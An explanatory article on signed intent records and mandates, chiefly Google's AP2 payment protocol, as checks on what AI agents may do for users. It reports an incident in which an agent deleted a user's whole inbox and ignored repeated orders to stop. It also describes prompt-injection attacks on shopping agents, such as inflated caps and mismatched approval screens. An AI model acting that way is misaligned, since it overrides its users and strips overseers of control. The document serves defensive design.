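# Intent records fixed in advance as a check on AI agents' actions

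## What an intent record is and what makes it a check

An intent record is a statement of what an AI agent may do on a user's behalf. The user approves it before the agent acts, and the agent cannot change it afterwards. A separate party or program, called the verifier, compares each action the agent proposes with the record and refuses any that do not match. A record can be as narrow as one signed shopping cart or as broad as a monthly spending limit. Payments are the most developed use, but researchers have also built such checks for e-mail, calendars, files and databases.

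### Agents, tool calls and what goes wrong

An agent here is software driven by a language model that takes actions for a user, such as buying, sending or deleting. The model only produces text, which tool calls turn into actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a tool call as a structured message from the model that names an operation, such as sending an e-mail or transferring funds, and gives its parameters. Ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. The sequence of calls depends on everything the model has read so far, including web pages, documents and messages that strangers wrote, and nobody writes it down beforehand.

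That last fact makes prompt injection possible, in which text in outside content changes what a language model does. For instance, a product page might contain an instruction for shopping agents to order from a different seller. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the specification of an open protocol that Google created for purchases by agents, assumes that nobody can currently prevent such attacks, so it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker.

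Agents also go wrong when there is no attacker. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. A defence that checks only where the address came from would allow the call, because the directory is a legitimate source. The researchers built 50 test cases of this type. A defence based on the source of each value let all 50 wrong calls through, while their own system, which also compares each value with a record of what the user asked for, let none through.

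Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, come up constantly in this field. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a document. Changing one character of the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash, so two parties can confirm that they hold identical documents by comparing a few dozen characters. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since, but the signature is not evidence that the signer read the document.

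### The general scheme

Let R be the approved record, a the proposed action, and h the list of the agent's earlier actions. The verifier runs a test, C(R, a, h), and the action takes effect only if the result is true.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular sneaker for at most $200, then leaves to do something else. AP2's documentation includes sample data for such a purchase, with an invented shoe. The table combines two documents that AP2 keeps separate, one for the shop and one for the payment companies.

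| What the user approved (R) | What the agent proposes (a) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", women's size 9 | One pair of the same shoe | Match |
| Seller: Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Match |
| Price: at most 20,000 US cents | 19,900 US cents | Match |
| Only the agent holding a particular key may use the record | A signature from that key | Match |
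| The record expires after one hour | Payment request 13 seconds after approval | Match |

All five lines have to match. A purchase at $201 fails on price, and a $150 pair in another colour fails on the item.

None of those lines looks at h, and the example shows why one should. A second pair at $199 would pass every line in the table just as the first did, and the user would be out $398. So C also needs a clause to the effect that h contains no completed purchase under R. When the user has approved a budget B, meaning a limit on a running total, the clause becomes an inequality:

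price(a) + (sum of the prices of all purchases in h) ≤ B

What to include in h is a design decision. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, counts an attempt against the agent's quota as soon as the monitor admits it, even if the outcome is unknown, because a tool can fail after authorization. Under this rule, a sneaker payment that timed out would use up the agent's one purchase and might leave the user without the sneakers. Counting only confirmed purchases would risk paying twice. When money is involved, counting every admitted attempt seems the better default.

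Besides tracking totals, a check needs a session's history to catch harmful combinations of actions. An agent with permission to read confidential documents and permission to send external e-mail can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system checks each request against the session's earlier actions and refuses prohibited combinations. To test the system independently of the model's susceptibility to attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. The protection also reduced the agents' rate of useful work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

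How much C catches depends on how much of the action the record specifies. Ameur and colleagues ran 200 attacks against a record that named only the kind of action, such as "send an e-mail", and it stopped none of them. An attacker who wants a copy of the summary can use the same tool and change only the recipient. Their full system also compares the arguments, and checks where each value came from and what database queries do. It let through 24 of the 200 attacks, but none of the 134 that changed whom or what a call would reach. All 24 altered free text that the user hadn't specified, such as an e-mail's subject line or the contents of a file, so the system had nothing to compare it with. The researchers supplied the correct records themselves, so these figures measure how well the comparison works, not how good a record an ordinary user would end up with.

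Even a perfect C tests something narrower than what the user cares about. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the rules, which a program can determine, from whether it does what the user wanted, which nobody can confirm by inspecting the user's mind. C remains true even if the approved seller ships a pair that falls apart in a week.

### Five conditions

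Many things express a user's wishes without constraining anything. An intent record works as a check on an agent when all of the following hold:

1. The user fixes the record before the agent acts.
2. The record is out of the agent's reach: the agent can neither alter it nor issue itself another.
3. The record is tied to this agent and this task.
4. Deterministic code makes the comparison, meaning code that gives the same answer every time it gets the same input.
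5. The comparison sits on every path by which the agent could produce the effect.

Much of this dates from the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with shared computers that a malicious user might subvert from inside. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is authorized to use. It had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test. A few years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the requirement to check every access to every object "complete mediation", and described it as the main foundation of a protection system.

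Anderson's monitor would let an agent do whatever its user is allowed to do. That is far too permissive for an agent, since users are allowed to empty their own inboxes and to spend $2,000 on shoes. Fixing an intent record for a single task narrows the test from what the user may do to what the user has asked for now. Muruaga similarly distinguishes classical access control, which checks whether someone has permission for an action, from a declared intent, which is used to check whether the action is relevant to the task.

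**The intent record must be fixed before the action.** If someone writes it afterwards, they can describe whatever happened, and the record will always match. Muruaga has the person who starts a session declare the intent at the outset, and rules out inferring it later from the agent's behaviour. The action must also stay the same once it has been checked. In Ameur and colleagues' system, the verifier hashes each call it approves, hashes it again just before the call runs, and blocks the call if the two hashes differ. Without that step, something could change a call's recipient between the check and the sending.

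**The agent must be unable to change the record.** In payments, a signature provides most of this protection. If the agent edits the cap from 20,000 cents to 200,000, the signature no longer matches the document. The signing key then needs protection too, and AP2 requires that the agent be unable to use it except through a trusted surface. This is a screen, not driven by a language model, on which the user reads and approves the record. Systems without signatures can keep the record in separate software that the agent can't access. The history h needs the same protection, since an agent that could delete purchases from it could spend its budget again.

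**The record is tied to one agent and task.** AP2 puts the agent's public key in the user's record so that a thief who steals a signed permission to spend $200 cannot use it without the matching private key. It also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a fuller version for agents that log in to websites and other services. Its record identifies the agent's key, the services the agent may deal with, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval from a person, whether it may pass its authority on, and an expiry date. The user signs the record with the same mechanism that passkeys use. Each later action carries the record's hash and a counter that only goes up, so a service can detect when someone reuses an old authorization.

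An intent record works as a check partly because deterministic code compares the agent's actions with it. Many companies instead have a second language model review an agent's commands before they run, according to *Tether* (2026). Such a reviewer can catch a lot, but it may read the same text that misled the agent, and an attacker can write text to mislead both. Under AP2, validation "MUST happen in deterministic code", even where the company doing the validating otherwise uses an agent. The verifier must also treat any constraint it does not recognize as a failure. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the reason for defaults of this kind. A faulty mechanism that grants permission item by item tends to refuse too much, and people complain, whereas a faulty list of prohibitions lets things through without anyone noticing.

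Deterministic code can make the same mistake every time it runs. Ameur and colleagues found and fixed one such mistake when they audited their decision logs. Their program had compared a list of recipients as if it were one long string, so an attacker's address added to the end got through. Mistakes like this are why Anderson wanted the mechanism small. *Agenra* goes further, with a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove that a program has certain properties. The proof covers only the rules someone installed, so it doesn't show whether a rule is missing.

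**On every path to the effect.** Covering every path is easier for payments, because the money has to pass through a payment company, where the verifier can sit. But an agent that also knows the user's card number can type it into any web shop, and the $200 record then has no effect on that purchase. An ordinary computer has many more paths. Most monitors watch tool calls, and *Kairos* (2026) argues that this catches only the actions an agent declares. A script that the agent writes and runs might open a network connection that no tool call mentions. The monitor in *Kairos* instead sits at the boundary of the isolated environment in which the agent runs, where all input and output has to pass. *Tether* addresses the related problem that a terminal command may not reveal what it will touch. It traces the requests the command makes to the operating system, translates them into plain actions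 such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and applies the rules to those. Another approach avoids unguarded paths by giving the agent only capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name one resource and grant the right to use it.

Complete mediation also applies over time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save effort. If a verifier approves an agent in the morning and reuses that approval in the afternoon, it will miss that the user cancelled the record at noon.

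### Near misses

The most common substitute for an intent record is a sentence in the agent's instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, included the words "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that the software had to compact (shorten) the earlier conversation to make room, which removed the instruction. The agent started deleting. Yue told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted the whole inbox and that Yue had to run to the computer to intervene.

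No attacker was involved and the instruction was clear, but it failed the condition that the record be out of the agent's reach. The only copy that mattered was in the agent's own working text, where routine housekeeping could erase it, and no code compared the deletions with it. If the mail software had refused every delete command until Yue approved a list, the messages would still be there even if the agent had forgotten the instruction. Muruaga makes the general point that a model can ignore prompts like "always ask before deleting", and an attacker can override them.

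A log that the system writes after an action fails the condition that the record come first. Even if it is complete and accurate, it cannot prevent the action. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, note that logs may list every call without showing what authority permitted it, so a log may not settle whether the agent overstepped. Saltzer and Schroeder called this substitute "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the owner will see the damage. They thought it a poor fit for computers, because a clever intruder can repair the damage and edit the log. A log is more useful when the action can be undone, as with the sample sneakers, which can be returned within 30 days, than when it can't, as with an e-mail sent to the wrong address.

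Asking the user to approve each action before it happens fails the condition on deterministic code, although it looks like a much stronger check. A program has no R to compare the action with, so a person has to notice what is wrong with the agent's proposal. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

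Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic concedes. But in a test with commands that really were dangerous, people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the developer blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since it published its data to justify switching users from manual review to the classifier, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. The classifier still let about one in nine dangerous commands through, and it does not meet the definition of a check on a record either.

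These figures also matter for designs that ask the user when the record is unclear. In one test by Ameur and colleagues, a strict version of their system blocked every attack but carried out only 14 of 30 legitimate requests, because it could not determine which database or service the user meant. A version that asked the user in such cases carried out 28 of 30 and still blocked every attack. The calculation assumes the user always answers correctly. If real users behave more like Anthropic's testers, the second result is much too optimistic.

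Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of whole plans, a higher rate than for single requests, and infers that people read plans but click through single requests. That may be right, but users may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with. Either way, asking a person one question about something substantial seems a better use of their attention than asking fifty about fragments, and an intent record needs their attention only once.

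Suppose the agent writes the record and the user signs it without reading it. This is plausible, because under AP2 the shopping agent assembles the content that the user is to approve, and Ameur and colleagues have a language model draft theirs from the user's request. Say a malicious web page has led the agent to write a cap of $2,000 instead of $200, and the user taps "approve". The record precedes the purchase, has a valid signature and names the right agent, and sound code checks every payment against it. It fails only the requirement that the record be out of the agent's reach, because the agent chose the content and nobody else looked at it.

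No verifier can detect whether the user read the record before signing it, since the signature is the same either way. The whole defence therefore depends on the user reading the record when the trusted surface displays it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the general point that people who have to translate their idea of what they want protected into a very different language will make mistakes. "At most $200, this shoe, this shop, within the hour" is close to how a buyer thinks, but a list of file patterns and permitted operations is not, so the user is more likely to sign whatever list the agent has drafted. A badly drafted record then becomes the weak point of the arrangement.

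### Older forms

Businesses worked this way long before AI agents existed. A purchase order states what a company has agreed to buy, in what quantity and at what price. The accounts department compares the supplier's invoice with the order, and usually with a warehouse note of what was delivered, and pays only if they match. Typically the person who places the order is not the one who releases the money, which keeps the record out of reach of anyone tempted to inflate it. A direct-debit mandate is less specific. The customer authorizes a named company to collect payments from a bank account, often with no maximum, because an electricity bill, for example, varies from month to month. This gives the bank little to compare, so much of the customer's protection is a right to a refund afterwards. In the euro area's standard consumer scheme, customers have eight weeks to reclaim even a payment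 they authorized. Designers of payment systems for agents have had to choose how much to rely on an exact description, as a purchase order does, and how much on a later remedy, as a direct debit does.

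## Approving one exact purchase: signed quotes and carts

A purchase order for one item at one price is about as strict as an intent record can get. The buyer approves a single transaction, including its seller and price, and the approval is not valid for anything else. In payments, an intent record with a digital signature is called a mandate, and one that approves a single exact purchase is a closed mandate. The verifier's test C(R, a, h) is true only if a matches R in every field and h contains no purchase already made under R. The verifier doesn't have to interpret anything, because the record contains no upper limits or lists of acceptable shops.

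### Dynamic linking

European banks already do a version of this for ordinary online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out "strong customer authentication", in which customers identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The procedure produces an authentication code, which the bank or other payment provider may accept only once. For online payments, Article 5 adds four requirements under the heading "dynamic linking":

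- The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be "specific to the amount of the payment transaction and the payee".
- The code that the provider accepts must correspond to the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to.
- "Any change to the amount or the payee" must invalidate the code.

The regulation prescribes no formula for the code. A bank's phone app could use a secret key to compute it from the amount, the payee and a random number, and the bank could repeat the calculation when the payment request arrives. If someone has changed €199 to €1,990 on the way, the two results differ and the bank refuses the payment. Article 5 also requires the provider to protect the integrity of what the payer sees throughout. If the payer approves on a device that also runs other software, such as a phone, the provider has to keep the approval in a separate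 secure environment.

Some purchases have no final price when the buyer approves them. If a cardholder agrees to let a hotel block a sum on the card, the code covers that sum. For a batch of payments, it covers the total and the named payees.

Providers may also skip the whole procedure for some payments, evidently because the regulators did not think exact approval was worth requiring every time. They may skip it for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since the last full authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. They may also skip it for payees on a list the customer has already approved, for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and for payments that their own analysis rates as low-risk. A $199 pair of sneakers costs too much for the small-payment exemption, but a bank with a low enough fraud rate might still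 allow the purchase without a code.

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. The Council adopted the new package on 29 October 2026, and its regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported. Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The package keeps strong customer authentication and clarifies when providers must use it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

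The code in dynamic linking doesn't cover the goods, so it remains valid if the gold sneakers are swapped for another $199 pair from the same shop. This gap matters little when people fill their own carts on the shop's page, but it is serious when an agent fills the cart, because the agent is most likely to go wrong in choosing the goods.

### From cart mandates to checkout mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. Its first version, 0.1, defined three kinds of signed document. A cart mandate recorded the exact goods, price and destination for a buyer who was present. An intent mandate contained the agent's ordinary-language description of what an absent buyer wanted. A payment mandate showed the card network and the buyer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

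*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, dates version 0.2 to April 2026. That version has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying, and the payment mandate goes to the payment companies and covers the money. Each has a closed form, for one exact transaction, and an open form, which sets limits within which the agent may choose later. Version 0.2 also added defences against replay (reusing a valid approval) after other researchers showed that an attacker could reuse version 0.1's mandates or attach them to a different context without detection.

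Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups are continuing to develop the standard. AP2 clearly draws on European law. Its glossary lists dynamic linking, and its closed payment mandate includes the same two fields that dynamic linking requires, an amount and a payee. The mandate also includes a hash of the merchant's cart, so that the approval covers the goods, which dynamic linking leaves out.

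### The roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Who might play it | Can a language model run it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping agent | The AI assistant the buyer talks to | Expected |
| Merchant | The shop | Allowed |
| Credential provider | A digital wallet that holds the buyer's card details | Allowed |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that takes card payments for the shop | Allowed |
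| Trusted surface | A wallet or bank app, a phone's operating system, a browser, or a fixed part of the agent's own app | Forbidden |

The trusted surface gets the strictest rule because it is the buyer's only view of what the signature will cover. A model that has read a malicious product page might describe a $299 cart as a $199 one, and the buyer would have no way to tell.

One company may play several or all of these roles, which is convenient but weakens the check. If the company that supplies the agent also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, it controls two of the parties that are supposed to constrain the agent.

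### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the buyer of the sneakers stays at the screen this time. In AP2's sample data the agent signs the closed mandates itself, under a broader permission from the buyer. When the buyer is present, the trusted surface signs the same fields, and the purchase runs as follows:

1. The buyer asks for the shoe. The agent fills a cart at Demo Merchant and goes to checkout.
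2. The merchant writes out the checkout: one pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", women's size 9, $199, standard shipping, returns within 30 days. It signs this document and sends it to the agent. The hash of the signed document, called the checkout hash, is a string of 43 characters starting with "NivWhu". Call it H.
3. The credential provider lists the buyer's payment options, and the agent picks the card ending in 4242.
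4. The agent drafts both mandates. The checkout mandate contains the merchant's signed document and H. The payment mandate contains H again, along with the payee (Demo Merchant), the amount (19,900 US cents) and the card.
5. The trusted surface displays the contents, confirms the buyer's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates once the buyer agrees.
6. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider. The provider verifies it and returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card details that is good only for this purchase.
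7. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the cart as it now stands, then passes the token and H to its payment processor.
8. The processor verifies the payment mandate inside the token, confirms that it contains the same H, and takes the payment.
9. The processor signs a payment receipt and the merchant signs a checkout receipt. Both go to the agent, and the credential provider gets the payment receipt too.

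The merchant signs the cart before the buyer approves anything. Version 0.1 of AP2 explains that this signature commits the merchant to supplying the listed goods at the stated price, so the buyer never approves a cart that the merchant might refuse to honour. Because the cart is a binding quote, the buyer has to settle any detail that could change the price, such as the delivery address, before the merchant signs.

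From step 6 onwards, the agent essentially just carries signed documents. It cannot alter them without invalidating a signature, and it has no access to the sensitive card data. A compromised agent can still lose a document or fail to deliver it, in which case the buyer doesn't get the shoes but loses no money.

Splitting the record in two also protects the buyer's privacy. The merchant learns what is in the cart, while the payment companies learn only the amount, the payee and H. A hash of the cart alone would not hide its contents well, because a payment company could hash every plausible cart from the shop's public catalogue until one matched. AP2 therefore requires merchants to use a signature method that includes randomness. H covers both the cart and the signature, so nobody can reproduce H from the catalogue alone.

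AP2 allows two arrangements for signing a mandate. In one, an outside issuer that merchants already trust gives the buyer a digital credential, which works with many different agents, and the app that holds the credential signs. In the other, the company that provides the agent runs the trusted surface and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but the "user-signed" mandate is then only the company's claim that the user agreed. Each merchant has to decide which agent companies to believe, and a buyer who never approved anything would have to dispute the purchase despite a valid signature.

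**Receipts.** A receipt is a short document signed by whoever accepted or refused the mandate. It contains the result, the issuer, the time and a hash of the closed mandate it answers. A receipt for a successful checkout also has an order number, a payment receipt has a payment number, and a receipt for a refusal has an error code. Two of the error codes end the attempt permanently. Another means that the merchant does not accept mandates, so the agent's software can send the buyer to an ordinary checkout. Because the agent cannot forge a receipt, anyone who reads the receipts can tell whether a purchase was completed or the agent only reported that it was, regardless of the weight a court or card network would give the receipts.

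### Changing one field

Most of the verification consists of comparing hashes. The merchant hashes the latest version of its signed checkout, J, and confirms that hash(J) equals the H in the checkout mandate. The processor confirms that the H from the merchant equals the H in the payment mandate. The table shows what happens if something changes after the buyer has approved the sneakers at $199. The last column gives the result if the approval had covered only the amount and the payee, as in European law.

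| Change after approval | Check that fails | Would amount and payee be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cart contains another colour, still $199 | Merchant: the cart's hash no longer equals H | No |
| The cart total rises to $249 | Merchant: the cart's hash no longer equals H | Yes |
| The agent changes 19,900 cents to 29,900 in the payment mandate | Credential provider: the signature does not match | Yes |
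| The agent names another shop as payee | Credential provider: the signature does not match | Yes |
| A thief uses the payment mandate for a different $199 cart at the same shop | Processor: the two hashes differ | No |

The two rows marked "No" show AP2's main addition to dynamic linking. The rule that European codes work only once wouldn't help in the last row, because the thief's purchase could be the code's first use.

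The table leaves out some substitutions that other bindings prevent. Without the merchant's signature, an agent could show the buyer a price that the merchant never offered. If the credential provider released tokens without a verified mandate, stolen card details would work anywhere.

Protection against replay is less settled. The European rule makes the payment provider responsible for ensuring single use. In AP2, an expiry date is an optional field on a closed mandate, and preventing replay depends largely on whether verifiers keep track of the mandates they have already accepted. Aviv and colleagues list single use among eight security requirements for a deployment. For the simplest arrangement, with one agent on each side, they score replay of a mandate at 6.3 out of 10, in the upper part of their medium band. The score measures the risk before any defences that a particular deployment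 might add.

A hash protects only what is in the document. AP2's sample checkout has no delivery address, so someone could divert the parcel after approval without changing H, and every comparison would still succeed. Version 0.1 included the delivery address in the cart mandate. Version 0.2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the merchant's shopping protocol, so a merchant that wants the hash to cover the address has to include it in the checkout.

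There is a similar gap in the rules for checking the amount. It appears as a total in the merchant's checkout and as a figure in the payment mandate, but the credential provider sees only the mandate. The processor is the obvious party to check that the charge, the mandate and the cart agree. AP2 requires it to verify that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout, which presumably includes the amount, but the rules don't explicitly describe that comparison.

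None of this can stop a dishonest shop either. Demo Merchant could send the processor the approved H, collect $199 and ship a different pair. The buyer would at least have a document, signed by the merchant, that describes the right pair.

Even when the payee matches the mandate exactly, the buyer may also not know who is selling the shoes. Aviv and colleagues point out that the mandate may name a marketplace while a seller whom the buyer never sees supplies the item and sets the price.

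### The screen

Everything above assumes that the buyer saw what the trusted surface signed. An example in AP2's documentation shows how this could fail. It is a request for a wallet to approve the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The shopping agent composes the request in two separate parts. One is text for the screen, with the merchant's name, the price and a small table listing the rabbit. The other contains the mandates that the wallet will sign.

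An attacker who controls the agent could put the $150 rabbit in the first part and mandates for a $1,500 television in the second. If the wallet displays the first and signs the second, the merchant finds a genuine cart with a matching hash, the credential provider finds a valid signature, and the buyer gets the television instead of the rabbit. A careful wallet would build its screen from the merchant's signed cart, or refuse to sign when the two parts disagree. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandates' content, so a wallet that relied on the agent's text would not meet the specification, but no later verifier could detect this.

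Aviv and colleagues therefore leave it to each deployment to make the display faithful. Their only assumption about the trusted surface is that no language model drives it, but ordinary code can also display the wrong text. European law is stronger here because it makes a payment provider responsible for protecting the display and requires auditors to examine that provider's security measures.

Even when the screen shows the cart accurately, the buyer still has to read it carefully. In one case AP2 describes, the agent picks blue shoes when the buyer wanted red, and the buyer approves the cart anyway. Every check passes, as it should, and the mandate becomes evidence that the buyer agreed to blue. Manipulating the cart before the buyer signs works in much the same way.

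### When an ordinary checkout will do

The hashes and signatures may be unnecessary when the buyer is present. According to AP2, the flow for a buyer who is present "can often be replaced with a traditional e-commerce journey", in which the merchant and the trusted surface communicate directly. The hashes and signatures are there because a possibly compromised agent carries the messages, so standard web security is enough when the agent doesn't carry them.

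The agent could fill the cart and give the buyer a link to Demo Merchant's checkout page. The buyer would see the gold sneakers there, and a European buyer's bank might then ask them to approve paying the exact amount to Demo Merchant. This would keep most of the protection, but no single hash would tie those shoes to that payment, and the buyer would have to leave the agent's app to finish the purchase.

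Even the convenience is uncertain, because under AP2 any party can still demand an extra confirmation through existing systems such as 3-D Secure, which banks use to approve online card payments. The buyer might then approve the same $199 purchase twice, once for the mandates and once for the bank. People quickly stop reading repeated requests, so the second approval may add very little.

There is no evidence yet from real purchases on whether closed mandates reduce fraud or mistakes. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own test system. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight as high in at least one arrangement, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The design seems good at preventing changes after approval, as intended. For a buyer who is at the screen anyway, that looks like a modest gain over a normal checkout. The merchant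 may benefit more, because it gets signed evidence of what the buyer agreed to.

Requiring the buyer to be present also excludes many of the errands people would most like to hand to an agent. AP2's examples are buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets the moment they become available. The buyer cannot approve the exact cart in advance because the merchant has not written it yet. The buyer must either be available to approve the cart when the time comes or have approved an open mandate beforehand.

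## Approving limits and budgets for an absent user

An open mandate is a signed intent record that sets limits on a purchase without specifying the exact purchase. The user approves the limits on the trusted surface and leaves. When the agent finds something that fits, it writes a closed mandate for that exact purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies receive both mandates and check that the purchase stays within the user's limits.

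### How an agent closes an open mandate

The agent's signature counts only because the open mandate names the agent's key, which the user has therefore approved. For the gold sneakers, AP2's steps are as follows:

1. The buyer asks for the shoe at no more than $200. The agent has to repeat back what it takes the task to be.
2. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate (this shoe, from Demo Merchant) and an open payment mandate (at most $200, paid to Demo Merchant). Both contain the agent's public key. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate, so nobody can combine this permission to pay with some other permission to shop.
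3. The trusted surface displays the limits and signs both mandates once the buyer agrees. The buyer leaves.
4. The agent fills a cart, and Demo Merchant signs a checkout for $199.
5. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them. Each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
6. The credential provider tests the payment limits and issues a token. The merchant tests the limits on seller and goods, then passes the token to its payment processor.

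The two open mandates go to different parties, so the merchant doesn't see the price limit. A shop that knew the buyer would pay $200 would have little reason to ask for less. The protection is incomplete because the merchant's payment processor may see the limit, and AP2 allows one company to be both merchant and processor. The agent can also hide entries in a list. If the buyer approved five shops, the agent reveals only the one it is dealing with.

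But because of the split, the payment companies never see the goods, so only the shop selling them checks the cart against the buyer's list before payment. A careless or dishonest shop could skip this check, and the payment would still go through.

### The tests

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints (machine-checkable limits), and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight. A purchase must satisfy every constraint in the user's mandates.

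| Constraint | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Allowed merchants | The seller is among the entries the agent has revealed from the list |
| Line items | The cart holds the required quantities of acceptable items and nothing else |
| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
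| Amount range | The amount lies between the minimum and the maximum, in the right currency |
| Execution date | The payment date falls within the permitted period |
| Reference | The purchase relies on the open checkout mandate with this hash |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the maximum |
| Budget | The total so far plus this payment does not exceed the maximum |

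AP2's *Agent Authorization* says that a constraint the verifier doesn't recognize counts as failed. This rule matters most when new types of constraint are added. Suppose a later version adds a constraint that tickets must be refundable. A verifier that ignored unfamiliar constraints would let the agent buy a non-refundable ticket under the user's signature. Under the rule, the verifier has to return an error, and the merchant can then ask the user to come back and approve the exact cart. The drawback is that a new type of constraint fails at every shop that hasn't updated its software, which gives agents a reason to stick to the old types. The rule also doesn't help when someone leaves a constraint out, so a payment mandate without a list of payees allows any payee.

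AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units, which could be expensive. It defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50. The definition of a budget gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. A program that read this as cents would stop the agent at $10, and the user would soon notice. The opposite mistake is worse, because if an agent wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the verifier read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000.

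Some limits come with no test for whether a purchase meets them. In AP2's example, the concert tickets have to be close to the main stage and cost no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but "close to the main stage" is hard to express unless the agent can list the identifiers of acceptable seats before the sale opens. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request may bring the user back to confirm, but the tickets may be gone by then.

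### Matching a cart to a list

The item test is harder when a list contains alternatives. AP2's example is a user who wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. The cart must meet both requirements, and no item may count towards both. The specification suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, the standard computer science problem of finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities.

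The network has a source at one end and a sink at the other:

- A pipe runs from the source to each requirement, with a capacity equal to the quantity the user wants. Here both capacities are 1.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each requirement to every item in the cart that would satisfy it. "Shoes" connects to red shoes and blue shoes, and "socks" connects to the socks.
- A pipe runs from each item in the cart to the sink, with a capacity equal to the quantity in the cart.

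Each unit that flows from source to sink pairs one thing the user wants with one thing in the cart. The cart passes if the largest possible flow equals both the total quantity the user wants and the total quantity in the cart.

| Cart | Wanted | In cart | Largest flow | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
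| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 2 | 3 | 2 | Fail |

A cart with red and blue shoes appears to have the right quantities, but only one unit can pass through the "shoes" requirement and none through "socks". The last cart contains everything the user wanted plus an extra pair of shoes, so the flow is less than the cart's total.

Simple counting would also work for this example, but the flow method is useful when the lists overlap. Suppose a user wants one pair in red or blue for a child who doesn't mind, and another pair that must be red. The cart correctly contains one red pair and one blue pair. A simple program might assign the red pair to the child who doesn't mind, find only a blue pair left, and refuse the cart. The largest flow is still 2, because the blue pair can go to that child and the red pair can meet the other request.

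The test compares product identifiers, not descriptions, so the user's "gold sneakers in a nine" must become a list of stock codes before the user leaves. One list also can't be split across several carts, so an agent that finds the shoes at one shop and the socks at another needs two checkout mandates. According to AP2, future extensions could allow such splitting but would have to prevent duplicate orders.

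### Why a budget needs memory

A verifier can run most of these tests using only the documents for the current purchase. The tests for recurrence and budget also depend on h, the list of the agent's earlier actions, so some program has to keep a record between purchases.

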